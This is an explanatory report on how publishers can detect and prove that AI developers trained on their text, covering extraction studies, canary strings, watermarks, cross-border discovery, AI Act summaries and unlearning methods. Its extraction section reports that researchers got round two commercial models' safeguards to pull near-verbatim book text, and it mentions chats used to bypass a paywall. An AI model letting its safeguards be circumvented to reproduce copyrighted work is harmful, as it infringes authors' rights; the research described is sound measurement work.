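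The comparison can also strengthen a claimant's case. Cooper and colleagues measured the probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to 50-token passages from books. Even the most likely passages from books it had not trained on had such small probabilities that the threshold for memorisation was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A passage with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ is therefore well above the threshold, though in practice no one could get the model to print it. A text's owner can use this method on any open-weight model, with a similar recent text for comparison. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) warns that recent books are imperfect controls, since they may quote older texts that the model did see.

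In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues published tests on four commercial models, *Extracting books from production language models*. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue, and counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. Two of the models did this only after the researchers had got round their safeguards. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

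| Model | Share of the book extracted | Cost of the continuation requests | Safeguards bypassed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

The procedure failed, as it should have, on a novel published after all four models were trained. It recovered 10% or less of the text of most of the other books under copyright. It would probably recover less of a local news story than of these famous books, because the web has far fewer copies of the story.

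Companies also withdraw commercial models. By the end of November 2025, for example, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its Claude app, so the newspaper should save its prompts and the answers, with dates, as soon as it gets a result. If the model is open-weight, the newspaper can keep its own copy and let the court's expert repeat the test.

The tests work on foreign models whose training data nobody outside the company knows. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* concluded from long verbatim matches that DeepSeek's V1 67B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B had trained on at least parts of some of the 200 books tested. Neither company had to cooperate. For Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, extractable passages covered 3.9% of the text for the DeepSeek model and 5.8% for Qwen, compared with 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B.

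Extraction does not show where the developer got the text. Microsoft's Phi 4 had not trained on whole copyrighted books, yet it completed a few passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The passages were quotations that appear all over the web, from sources including the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. If a developer copied the newspaper's article from another site, the newspaper still has a copyright claim. But a claim that the developer broke the newspaper's terms of use, or ignored its robots.txt file, requires proof that the developer took the text from the newspaper's own site. The newspaper's server logs may help prove this if the crawler identified itself accurately.

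*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) tries to identify where models got the text they reproduce. Its researchers fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek to write in an author's style, and recovered text from books that were not in the fine-tuning data. About 90% of the recovered passages longer than 150 words did not appear in two collections of web text totalling over 8 trillion tokens, which is good evidence that the developers had the full books. The researchers also found 80 of the 81 books in Books3 or LibGen, two collections of pirated books. This is weaker evidence of where the developers got them, because LibGen holds most well-known books.

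The same study's headline claim, that the models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book, is not reliable enough for a court filing. Cooper found that the figure includes any run of five matching words, such as "two cups on the table". The researchers also prompted the models with detailed summaries of the text they were looking for and generated about a hundred times as much text as each book contains. They ran no comparison with books the models had not seen. Cooper published his criticism because people preparing lawsuits had been asking him about the study.

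Failing to extract a text from a model does not help the developer show that the text wasn't used in training, because longer prompts may extract more. The open-weight study extracted about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

### Canaries and copyright traps

The newspaper can solve the problem of the unknown error rate if it adds a canary to its pages before they are crawled. A canary is a random, unique string placed in data so that the owner can detect later use of the data. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding one in a web page's code, where readers will not see it and nobody will quote it.

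Suppose the newspaper writes a list of 1,000 random strings, picks one by lottery and puts it on its site. When the model comes out, the newspaper measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the developer did not train on the site, the lottery could not have affected the model, so the published string is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first.

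In general, if the list has *N* strings and the newspaper accuses the developer whenever the published string is among the top *k*, the false positive rate is at most *k*/*N*. This holds however the model behaves. Even if one string happens to rank high, the lottery had only a 1/*N* chance of picking it. The newspaper doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data.

The proof depends on a fair lottery and a list fixed in advance. Otherwise, a developer would suggest that the newspaper had made up the 999 losing strings afterwards. The newspaper could address this objection by depositing the list and the lottery result with a notary.

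Getting the model to learn the string is difficult. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted made-up sentences, called copyright traps, into books before training a model of 1.3 billion parameters from scratch. Detection worked for longer traps repeated 1,000 times in one book, but with an AUC of only 0.75. Whole documents need far fewer copies. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the test detected 6% of scientific papers that appeared once in the training data, 14% at two copies, 41% at four and 79% at eight. The figures for two or more copies each come from about 100 pairs, and all the figures again depend on the twin. A publisher cannot rely on any single number of copies, since the results range from eight copies for a long paper to a thousand for a sentence.

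Repeating a trap can also be less effective because most developers deduplicate their data, removing repeated text before training. If the software keeps one copy of each passage, 1,000 identical traps become one. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes varying each copy slightly, so that software looking for exact repeats misses them. It notes that quality filters might still remove the traps, that the extra sentences would probably make the text harder to read, and that a developer who knew about the traps could remove them.

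The newspaper could instead give each article its own string, drawn from its own list, and combine the many weak results. If it marks 1,000 articles and the developer did not use them, about 500 of the strings will rank in the top half of their lists, and the chance of 560 or more doing so is less than 1 in 10,000. Because no string repeats, this method avoids deduplication, but a model may learn almost nothing from a short string that appears only once in its training data. The experiments on single exposure used whole documents, so they don't show whether this is so for short strings.

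### Watermarks that pass into a model

A watermark runs through the whole text. Software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" lists, changing the division as the text goes on, and rewrites the text with slightly more green words than chance would produce. A model trained on enough of this text also comes to favor green words slightly. Researchers call a watermark that passes into a model this way "radioactive".

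To test a model, the owner feeds it the marked text and checks at each position whether the model's most likely next token is green. If half the vocabulary is green, a model that was not trained on the text should choose green about half the time, and the calculation is the same as for the 1,000 strings. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) points out that if a green phrase occurred earlier in the test passage, the model may be repeating it, which would look like a sign of training.

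Zhang and colleagues report that owners can detect a watermark with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text carries it. A single newspaper could not reach that share. OLMo 2's main training run used about 4 trillion tokens, and 5% of that is 200 billion, far more than any newspaper has ever printed. The newspaper would also have to let software reword its journalists' articles, including the quotations unless it took care to protect them.

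Watermarks are much more useful where one source supplies a large part of the training data, as in distillation. *TextSeal* (2026) reports a test in which a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-3B, was trained on another model's watermarked outputs. Its score on school mathematics problems rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, about as much as with unwatermarked outputs, and the watermark was still detectable in it. An American developer could watermark its chatbot's answers and then test any Chinese model whose weights are public. Honest customers would get answers of the same quality, whereas the agencies' suggestion of degrading answers to suspected distillers could give some of them worse answers. But the watermark would not show who opened the accounts, and a model trained on answers that other people had posted online would also test positive.

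The method also exists for images and tables, with varying success. *BitMark* (2025) is an image watermark that shows up in the output of models fine-tuned on marked images. Other image watermarks may not, because some image generators compress images and add noise during training, which seems to destroy the mark. *RaMark* (2026) applies the method to tables and simulates a registry of 100,000 owners, each with a secret key. A registry needs a much lower false positive rate per key than a single owner does. If each key had a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, checking one innocent dataset against all of them would produce about 100 false matches.

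A cruder technique is to teach the model a hidden mistake that the data's owner can later check for, such as misclassifying any picture that contains a certain pattern. *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this puts errors into the model, and that the people harmed by them may have nothing to do with the dispute. A newspaper that used this technique could itself be sued over those errors.

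### Content credentials, manifests and opt-outs

Owners can also attach a record to their data saying where it came from or how others may use it. Training does not carry these records into the weights, so no test on the finished model will find them. The records can show that the developer knew, or could have known, whose data it was, but only if someone obtains the developer's copy of the data.

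Content credentials follow the C2PA standard, from a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A credential is a signed record inside a media file that can include who made a picture, what tool they used, and how it was edited afterward. The owner can add a statement refusing AI training. The record also contains a digital fingerprint of the file, so anyone can check whether the file has changed since it was signed.

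A credential usually survives only in an exact copy of the file. It is lost when someone takes a screenshot, copies and pastes an article's text, or uses a program that saves a new version without copying the record. Developers normally resize pictures before training, so few credentials are likely to survive that process. Some owners therefore add an invisible watermark that points to a copy of the record online.

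A dataset manifest lists each item in a dataset, typically with its address, source and licence, and sometimes a fingerprint. With fingerprints, the newspaper can check whether a particular version of its article is listed. Without them, it knows only that the developer listed the address, and the page may have changed since. Manifests also degrade when people copy, merge and republish datasets. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023 and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%.

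Machine-readable opt-outs such as robots.txt record only the owner's wishes, for a whole site or parts of it. If another site republishes a newspaper's article, the crawler follows the republishing site's robots.txt, which may allow everything. A visible watermark stays in a copied picture, but software has trouble recognizing it as a refusal. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) tested four models for finding such marks in scraped image collections: a ready-made watermark detector, a model fine-tuned for the study, and two general models that read images.

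An opt-out has legal force only if it was in place when the crawler visited. The newspaper may have edited its robots.txt file many times since, so it should keep dated copies. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, also saves the robots.txt files it fetches, so the newspaper may be able to prove from an independent source what its file contained on a given day.

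## Getting training records from a company in another country

A developer can find out whether it trained on the newspaper's articles by searching its own files, without a statistical test. Its crawler logs list the addresses it fetched and the dates, which would show whether it took an article from the newspaper's own site. Its manifests list the datasets it bought or downloaded. Its final training set contains what was left after filtering, and an expert with access could search it for an article's text.

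These files are in B, and most legal systems give a claimant little power to demand them. A German court, for instance, normally orders a party to produce only particular documents that the other side can identify, and the newspaper cannot identify files it has never seen. Suno had to disclose the extent of its infringements only after GEMA had won. English courts require wider disclosure, but Getty still found no evidence that anybody had trained Stable Diffusion in Britain. American courts require more disclosure than either.

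### Discovery in American courts

In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, during a stage called discovery. A party must produce any such documents it possesses or controls, even if they are in another country. If it refuses, the other side can ask the judge to order it to produce them, and a party that disobeys the order risks fines or even losing the case.

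The *New York Times* used discovery to examine OpenAI's training data, which its lawyers searched on machines OpenAI provided. In November 2024 a change to one machine wiped the folder structure of a drive that held their search results. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the *Times* had requested the change, that no data was lost, and that the lawyers only had to run the searches again.

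A foreign claimant can use discovery by suing in the United States, if the court has jurisdiction over the developer. In September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued the Shanghai company that trades as MiniMax and its Singapore affiliate over the video generator Hailuo. Specialists told the studios that delivering the complaint could take eight to 24 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*, and in December the judge threatened to dismiss the case because 90 days had passed without delivery. MiniMax's American lawyers then agreed to accept the papers, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Disney v. Minimax case marches on* (2026) reports. In May 2026 the court held that it had jurisdiction over both companies and let the claims over training go ahead, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026).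 The studios can therefore ask for MiniMax's training records, but no judge appears to have ruled on such a request yet.

### The Hague Evidence Convention

The official way to collect evidence abroad is a letter of request. Under the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970, a court in one member country sends the letter to a central authority in another, and a local court gathers the evidence under its own rules. Between countries without such a treaty, letters go through diplomatic or consular channels. Mondaq's *Tips for Requesting Letters Rogatory for Discovery from Foreign Jurisdictions* warns that this can be prohibitively slow.

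Article 23 of the convention lets a member refuse letters that seek documents for American-style discovery, and many members have done so. Germany refused them all until 2022. It now accepts a letter if it describes the documents precisely, they are directly relevant to the outcome, and a party to the case holds them. China accepts requests only for documents that the letter clearly lists and that are closely connected to the dispute.

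American claimants would rather use discovery, and the Supreme Court decided in 1987 that they usually may. The case, U.S. Supreme Court's *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. United States District Court* (1987), arose from the crash of a French-built aircraft in Iowa. The manufacturers, two companies owned by the French state, argued that the plaintiffs could get documents in France only through the convention. The Court held that the convention is optional. A judge must decide in each case whether to insist on it, guided by comity, the respect that courts owe to other countries' laws and interests. The Court listed five factors:

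- how important the documents are to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether the claimant can get it in another way
- whether a refusal would harm important American interests more than compliance would harm those of the country where the documents are

### Laws against handing over evidence

France has a blocking statute, a law that forbids people to give evidence to foreign courts except through official channels. Since 1980 it has covered economic, commercial, industrial, financial and technical documents, and violators face up to six months in prison and a fine of €18,000. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* that American courts can still order production despite such a law. French prosecutors have rarely used the French statute. In the best-known case, a lawyer was fined €10,000 in 2007.

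Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement. A letter of request under the Hague Evidence Convention meets this condition. But Article 48 leaves other legal grounds for a transfer intact, including Article 49, which permits transfers that are necessary for legal claims. A German developer can therefore often send its records lawfully, after removing personal data that the case does not require. American judges have not treated the GDPR as much of an obstacle. In *Finjan v Zscaler* (2019), a California court ordered a company to produce a British employee's emails, partly because a protective order restricted who could see them.

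China's laws are broader. Article 36 of its Data Security Law forbids organisations in China from giving foreign courts or law enforcement agencies data stored there without the Chinese authorities' approval. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies the same rule to personal data. Both laws took effect in 2021, and American courts soon had to decide how much weight to give them.

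In *Cadence Design Systems Inc. v. Syntronic* (2022), a dispute over allegedly pirated software, a California court had ordered Syntronic to send computers from China for inspection. Syntronic replied that China's privacy law required its employees' consent. The law waives consent where a company must handle the data to meet a statutory obligation, but Syntronic argued that a foreign order creates no such obligation until a Chinese court recognises it. The court held that the waiver covers obligations under foreign law. In *Owen v. Elastos Foundation* (2023), a cryptocurrency case in New York, Judge Moses adopted the same reading. The defendants in that case had first agreed to search the files of 19 people and only later invoked the privacy law.

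The California ruling did not address the strongest objection under Chinese law. Winston & Strawn's *When US Discovery Meets China's New Data and Privacy Laws* points out that neither side raised Article 41, which requires approval from the Chinese authorities even if the employees consent.

In a case between two makers of electric motors, the Chinese defendants also relied on China's amended Counterespionage Law and submitted a letter from a local Bureau of Commerce. According to King & Wood Mallesons' *US federal court rules that PRC secrecy laws are insufficient basis*, the court called the threat of sanctions speculative and ordered the defendants to produce the requested material. Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* notes that the bureau's letter seemed to require permission only for cases involving "important data".

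Chinese objections fared better in a case against the ride-hailing company DiDi, whose American investors accuse it of misleading them. DiDi submitted more than 40,000 documents to the Chinese authorities, who let it produce about 37,000 in full and 1,500 with redactions. It withheld about 2,100. In January 2025, Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered a DiDi witness to testify, at a time when he thought it unclear whether Chinese law prohibited the testimony. In March, Kaplan (2025), in *In re DiDi Global Inc. Securities Litigation*, accepted that Chinese law did prohibit handing over the withheld documents. He found the comity question much closer and declined to order full production, "at least yet".

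DiDi's list of withheld documents described almost every one as "government information", so he ordered a new list with enough detail for the investors to judge each document's importance and ask again for particular ones. He also noted that DiDi's witness had since answered nearly every relevant question, and that DiDi reported no punishment for it. A Chinese developer that merely cites Article 36 will therefore probably lose in an American court, while one that has asked for approval and been refused has a reasonable chance of withholding some of its records.

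### Training logs in Shanghai and Munich

Suppose the newspaper sues a Chinese developer in California and asks for every entry in the developer's crawler logs under the newspaper's web address over three years. The request is specific, and the logs could settle whether the developer took the articles from the site. A request for "all training data" would be easier to resist. Because the outside tests are weak, the newspaper can also argue that it has no other way to find out.

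The developer created the logs in China, which helps its case. It could also argue that the American interest is small because the newspaper is in country A and the training took place in China, whereas in the DiDi case Americans had bought the shares. The newspaper could answer this argument better if the developer sells the model to Americans.

The weight of China's interest depends on what its authorities do. Logs of visits to a foreign newspaper reveal little about China, and officials may approve their release, as they did for most of DiDi's documents. But Beijing threatened countermeasures in the dispute over distillation, so it might refuse on principle. If it does, the newspaper should look for copies outside China. The banks that managed DiDi's share sale had already produced 1,527 of the 1,556 documents on the list of redactions in that case. A U.S. data broker that supplied the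 developer might have a manifest of what it sold.

If the logs were in Munich, the judge would have less reason to bypass official channels. A letter of request for precisely described logs meets Germany's conditions and satisfies Article 48 of the GDPR. Many American judges would probably order the company to produce them anyway, since the logs contain little personal data and a German court could take months to act.

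The developer might still refuse to obey. In *Société Internationale v Rogers* (1958), Swiss law prevented a company from producing bank records. The Supreme Court held that a judge should not dismiss a company's case if it had tried in good faith to comply, but could draw unfavourable inferences about the records' contents. The newspaper could ask the judge to infer that the logs would have shown its articles. That inference could be enough to prove copying, but it would not identify the datasets that the developer should delete.

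### American evidence for a foreign lawsuit

Section 1782 of title 28 of the United States Code allows a federal court to order a person who "resides or is found" in its district to give evidence for a foreign proceeding. A foreign newspaper that sued OpenAI at home could therefore apply to the federal court in San Francisco for the crawler logs. It would not have to show that its home court could have ordered OpenAI to produce them.

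The American judge may still refuse. The Supreme Court set out what judges should consider in *Intel v AMD* (2004), in which the chipmaker AMD wanted documents from Intel to support a complaint to the European Commission. Judges consider whether the foreign court could order the evidence itself, whether it would welcome American help, whether the applicant is trying to get around foreign limits on evidence, and whether the request is too burdensome. The Court held that AMD was eligible to apply, but the lower court then refused the application, after the Commission had said clearly that it did not want the documents.

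OpenAI would point out that it is already a party to the case in the newspaper's country, so the judge there can order it to produce the logs. The newspaper could reply that such an order would be of little use if the judge has limited powers of discovery. A letter from that judge asking for the documents would make the newspaper's application much stronger.

Section 1782 cannot be used to get records from a developer with no presence in the United States. Since *ZF Automotive v Luxshare* (2022), it also excludes private commercial arbitration, so a newspaper that puts an arbitration clause in its contracts gives up this source of evidence.

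### Discovery against erasure

Discovery can also stop a company from deleting data that people have asked it to delete. The *Times* feared that OpenAI was deleting chats in which users had got round the newspaper's paywall. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all "output log data that would otherwise be deleted". She wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate amount of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

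OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order to keep them covered users of ChatGPT's free, Plus, Pro and Team versions, but not Enterprise or Edu. It also covered business customers who connected their own software to OpenAI's models, unless they had a special agreement on data retention. OpenAI challenged the order and stored the chats separately, where only a small legal and security team could open them.

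The order had no exception for Europe. If a woman in Lyon deleted a chat about her health in June 2025, she could not make OpenAI erase its copy. Article 17 of the GDPR allows a company to keep data it needs for legal claims, but OpenAI probably did not need every European user's deleted chats to show how some people had avoided a paywall. OpenAI did not say whether the order violated the GDPR, only that it was complying "because we must follow the law".

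The two sides agreed to end the arrangement in the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September, and it no longer had to keep the stored chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. But it agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to 89 web domains, wherever the users are. These domains include *liverpoolbuzz.co.uk* and *labrujuladigital.es*, so some Europeans' deleted chats may still be in storage. OpenAI also still holds the chats it had preserved from users elsewhere.

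The *Times* also wanted to read chats, and OpenAI says it first asked for 1.4 billion of them. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that she rejected OpenAI's offer to search the sample and produce only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work. Unrelated chats could also help test OpenAI's fair use defence, since they show what people use ChatGPT for.

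District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards that had persuaded her: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of chats OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited how the plaintiffs could use the chats. OpenAI complied. Removing names does not always make a chat anonymous, because people often describe their jobs, illnesses and families in the text.

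The same problem affects training data. OpenAI told the Delhi court that deleting its data would conflict with American law, meaning its duty to preserve evidence for the lawsuits against it. If the newspaper sues a developer in California, the developer may have to keep its copy of the readers' comments until the case ends, even if a reader has a valid claim to erasure. A supervisory authority could meanwhile order the developer to stop using the comments and let only its lawyers access them, much as OpenAI did with the deleted chats.

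### What regulators can demand

Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a supervisory authority can order a company to provide information, audit it, and demand access to its data, equipment and premises. A company that denies access risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An authority can send questions to a developer in another country, but its inspectors cannot enter the developer's offices there without that country's permission. When Italy's authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

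An authority may learn more by questioning a company in its own country. In the Alipay case, the PIPC could investigate Kakao Pay directly because it is a Korean company. Similarly, if the newspaper's media-analysis partner were in France, a French authority could ask it what it had exported and to whom. If a crawler had collected the data, there would be no such partner to question.

Article 50 of the GDPR requires the European Commission and data protection authorities to develop cooperation with regulators abroad, but it cannot oblige those regulators to help. Britain's ICO and its Australian counterpart began a joint investigation of Clearview in 2020, although neither could search the company's American offices. In the United States, the SAFE WEB Act of 2006 allows the Federal Trade Commission to demand documents on behalf of a foreign agency investigating fraud or similar conduct. A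 European authority might get this help if it accuses a developer of deceiving its users, but would find it harder if it objects only to scraping.

### Training-data summaries under the AI Act

The AI Act requires every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including an open-weight model, to provide a summary of its training data. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models released before then have until August 2027. Advocate General Szpunar would have copyright owners rely on these summaries.

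The European Commission's template requires the developer to name its crawlers, give the period of collection and list large public datasets. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must also list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much it took from each. A small company need only list the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower. A newspaper with thousands of articles might well make the list, since most websites are tiny. But the list would not show which articles the developer took, or whether it also took the readers' comments.

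In practice, the summaries have contained much less. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 summaries in early August 2026. None named the sites its developer had crawled. Most listed Common Crawl without identifying the version, so readers could not look up the pages in it. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary. The lab also found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol may not need its own if Luna is its base model.

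Even with a complete summary, the newspaper would have to prove in court that the developer used its work. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains that the Commission's AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but will not check whether the developer used a particular work. A summary that named the newspaper's domain would be useful evidence in court, and could also justify a specific request for the logs in an American lawsuit.

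### The AI Office's first requests

The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

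The Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that these included developers that had not published a summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright, but she did not name them. If a developer ignores the first request, the Commission can send a second, and can fine the developer for ignoring that one.

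Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) warns that giving the AI Office inaccurate information or refusing it access to a model may lead to enforcement action. However, JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not generally give the Commission the direct power to interview staff or inspect premises that it has under the EU's laws on large online platforms. The Office therefore depends heavily on the documents a developer chooses to send.

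The Commission has proposed draft procedural rules that would restart the five-year deadline for fines at each of six investigative steps, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The AI Office does not appear to have fined anyone as of early December 2026.

The newspaper can report a developer through the Office's new complaint tool, but it has no right under the Act to see the developer's answers, which the Office must keep confidential. If the Office corrects a developer's summary, the newspaper will learn only what the developer then has to publish.

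## Ways to remove data from a trained model

Suppose the developer's logs show that it trained on the newspaper's articles and its readers' comments, and a court or supervisory authority orders it to erase them. The developer can delete the stored text once it has found every copy. If the order also covers the model, "erase" could mean any of five things, listed here from the most complete to the least:

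| Measure | Effect on the weights | Main cost | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying the model | Deletes them | Everything the model learned from other data | Copies and derived models |
| Retraining without the data | Replaces them all | A full training run | Whatever other texts reveal |
| Retraining part of the model | Replaces some of them | Part of a training run, and some accuracy | Whatever other texts reveal |
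| Approximate unlearning | Adjusts them | Little computing, and some accuracy | Often the data itself, in a form that is harder to get out |
| Filtering outputs | None | Very little | All of the data |

### What counts as removed

Researchers compare the altered model with the one the developer would have had if it had never used the data. Training starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Researchers therefore compare all the models that unlearning could produce with all those that training without the data could produce. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) counts data as removed if training on them and then unlearning them gives exactly the same distribution of models as training without them.

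A looser definition allows a small difference. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) states it as two conditions:

Pr[U(A(D), M) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D∖M) ∈ T] + δ

Pr[A(D∖M) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(D), M) ∈ T] + δ

- *D* is the full training set, *M* is the part that the developer must remove, and *D∖M* is everything else.
- *A* is the training procedure, so *A(D)* is the model it produces from *D*.
- *U* is the unlearning procedure, which takes the trained model and *M* and returns an altered model.
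- *T* is any set of possible models, such as all those that can complete a particular article. The conditions must hold for every such set.
- *Pr* is the probability, given the randomness in training and unlearning.
- *ε* (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. The number *e* is about 2.718, so an ε of 0 allows no difference in the ratio.
- *δ* (delta) is a small extra allowance on top of that limit.

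Suppose that, once in 1,000 runs, retraining without an article produces a model that can complete the article. With an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.00001, unlearning may produce such a model at most about 1.1 times in 1,000. With an ε of 5, the limit rises to about 148 times in 1,000, which is too high to give much assurance. A developer that advertises "certified" unlearning should therefore have to state its ε.

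The usual way to meet these conditions is to move the weights close to where retraining would have put them, then add random noise to hide the remaining gap. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) gives the noise for each weight a standard deviation of at least (Δ/ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)), where Δ is an upper limit on the gap. With an ε of 1 and a δ of 0.00001, that is nearly five times Δ. In a model with seven billion weights, the noise would shift the full set of weights by a distance of about 400,000 times Δ, so the model would stop working unless Δ is minute.

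*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports that nearly all methods with proofs of removal were developed for classifiers and similar systems, and that they do not carry over directly to generative models. No developer can currently offer a useful guarantee of removal for a large language model it trained in the ordinary way.

### Destroying or retraining the model

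Destroying a model removes the newspaper's data along with everything the model learned from anyone else. Bogen and colleagues consider this an extreme reading of Article 17 if a single person has asked for erasure. Destruction is easier to justify when the developer had no right to most of the training data, as in the Alipay case. An order to destroy the model must also cover the dataset, or the developer can train the same model again.

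Retraining from scratch on the remaining data automatically meets the strict definition. France's supervisory authority, the CNIL, considers it the most effective remedy (*Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, 2026). Because a full run is expensive, the CNIL lets developers collect requests and retrain periodically. The GDPR gives developers one month to respond to a request, or three in complex cases, and they can use filters until the next training run.

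Retraining is possible only if the developer still has the data. The CNIL does not require a developer that cannot identify the people in its training set to keep the set just to answer such requests. A developer that deletes its dataset early, which is usually good privacy practice, therefore loses the best way to erase anyone from the model.

Even a retrained model may produce the data. It can still learn the reader's comment from another person's page that quotes it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because some people had shared holiday photographs from Disney World. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports a similar result on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. A model trained without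 the data on some of these authors still answered a considerable share of the questions about them correctly, probably because the invented biographies resemble one another. A correct answer about the reader therefore does not prove that the developer disobeyed the order.

### Retraining one shard

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a method for retraining only part of a model, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer has to set it up in advance:

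1. It divides the training data at random into, say, 20 shards, with each record in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard.
3. It feeds each shard to its model in slices, and saves the weights before adding each new slice.
4. When somebody uses the system, all 20 models process the query and vote on the answer.

If one reader asks for erasure, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held her comment. That shard is 5% of the data, and retraining can start from the last weights saved before training reached the comment. If the comment is equally likely to be in any slice, starting from saved weights cuts the work of retraining that model by about a third on average.

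This saving shrinks as deletion requests accumulate. A random deletion has a 19/20 chance of missing any given shard, so 20 deletions all miss it with a probability of (19/20)²⁰, or about 36%. On average, 20 deletions affect about 64% of the shards, so a developer that processes them together has to retrain about 13 of its 20 models. Sixty deletions affect about 95% of the shards. Processing the 20 requests one at a time takes more computation, since 20 retrainings on a twentieth of the data add up to a full training run. An article that appears on 20 websites can require as much retraining as 20 requests, unless the developer has put all the copies in the same shard.

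In experiments with 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for eight deletions from the Purchase dataset and 2.45 times faster for 18 deletions from SVHN. Both datasets are simple, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on each. On ImageNet, a much harder task, SISA was only 1.36 times faster for 39 deletions, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each model was trained on too few pictures of each kind. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points, but SISA cannot quickly remove data from that first model.

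Bourtoule and colleagues also simulated a company operating in several countries with different privacy laws. The company did less retraining when it grouped the records that people were most likely to want deleted. A developer in B could similarly put pages from European websites in a few shards.

SISA is poorly suited to language models. Each of the 20 models would learn from only a twentieth of the text, and the developer would have to run all of them to answer each question. Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody can convert an existing model, such as Meta's Llama 3 405B, to SISA.

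### Approximate unlearning

Most work on language models therefore tries to alter the existing weights, which takes far less computing than retraining. There are three main approaches.

Gradient ascent reverses the training step, moving each weight in the direction that raises the loss on the unwanted passage. The loss has no upper limit, so if the process continues long enough, the model produces nonsense on every subject. Developers therefore usually add a second objective that preserves the model's performance on a sample of other data, called the retain set.

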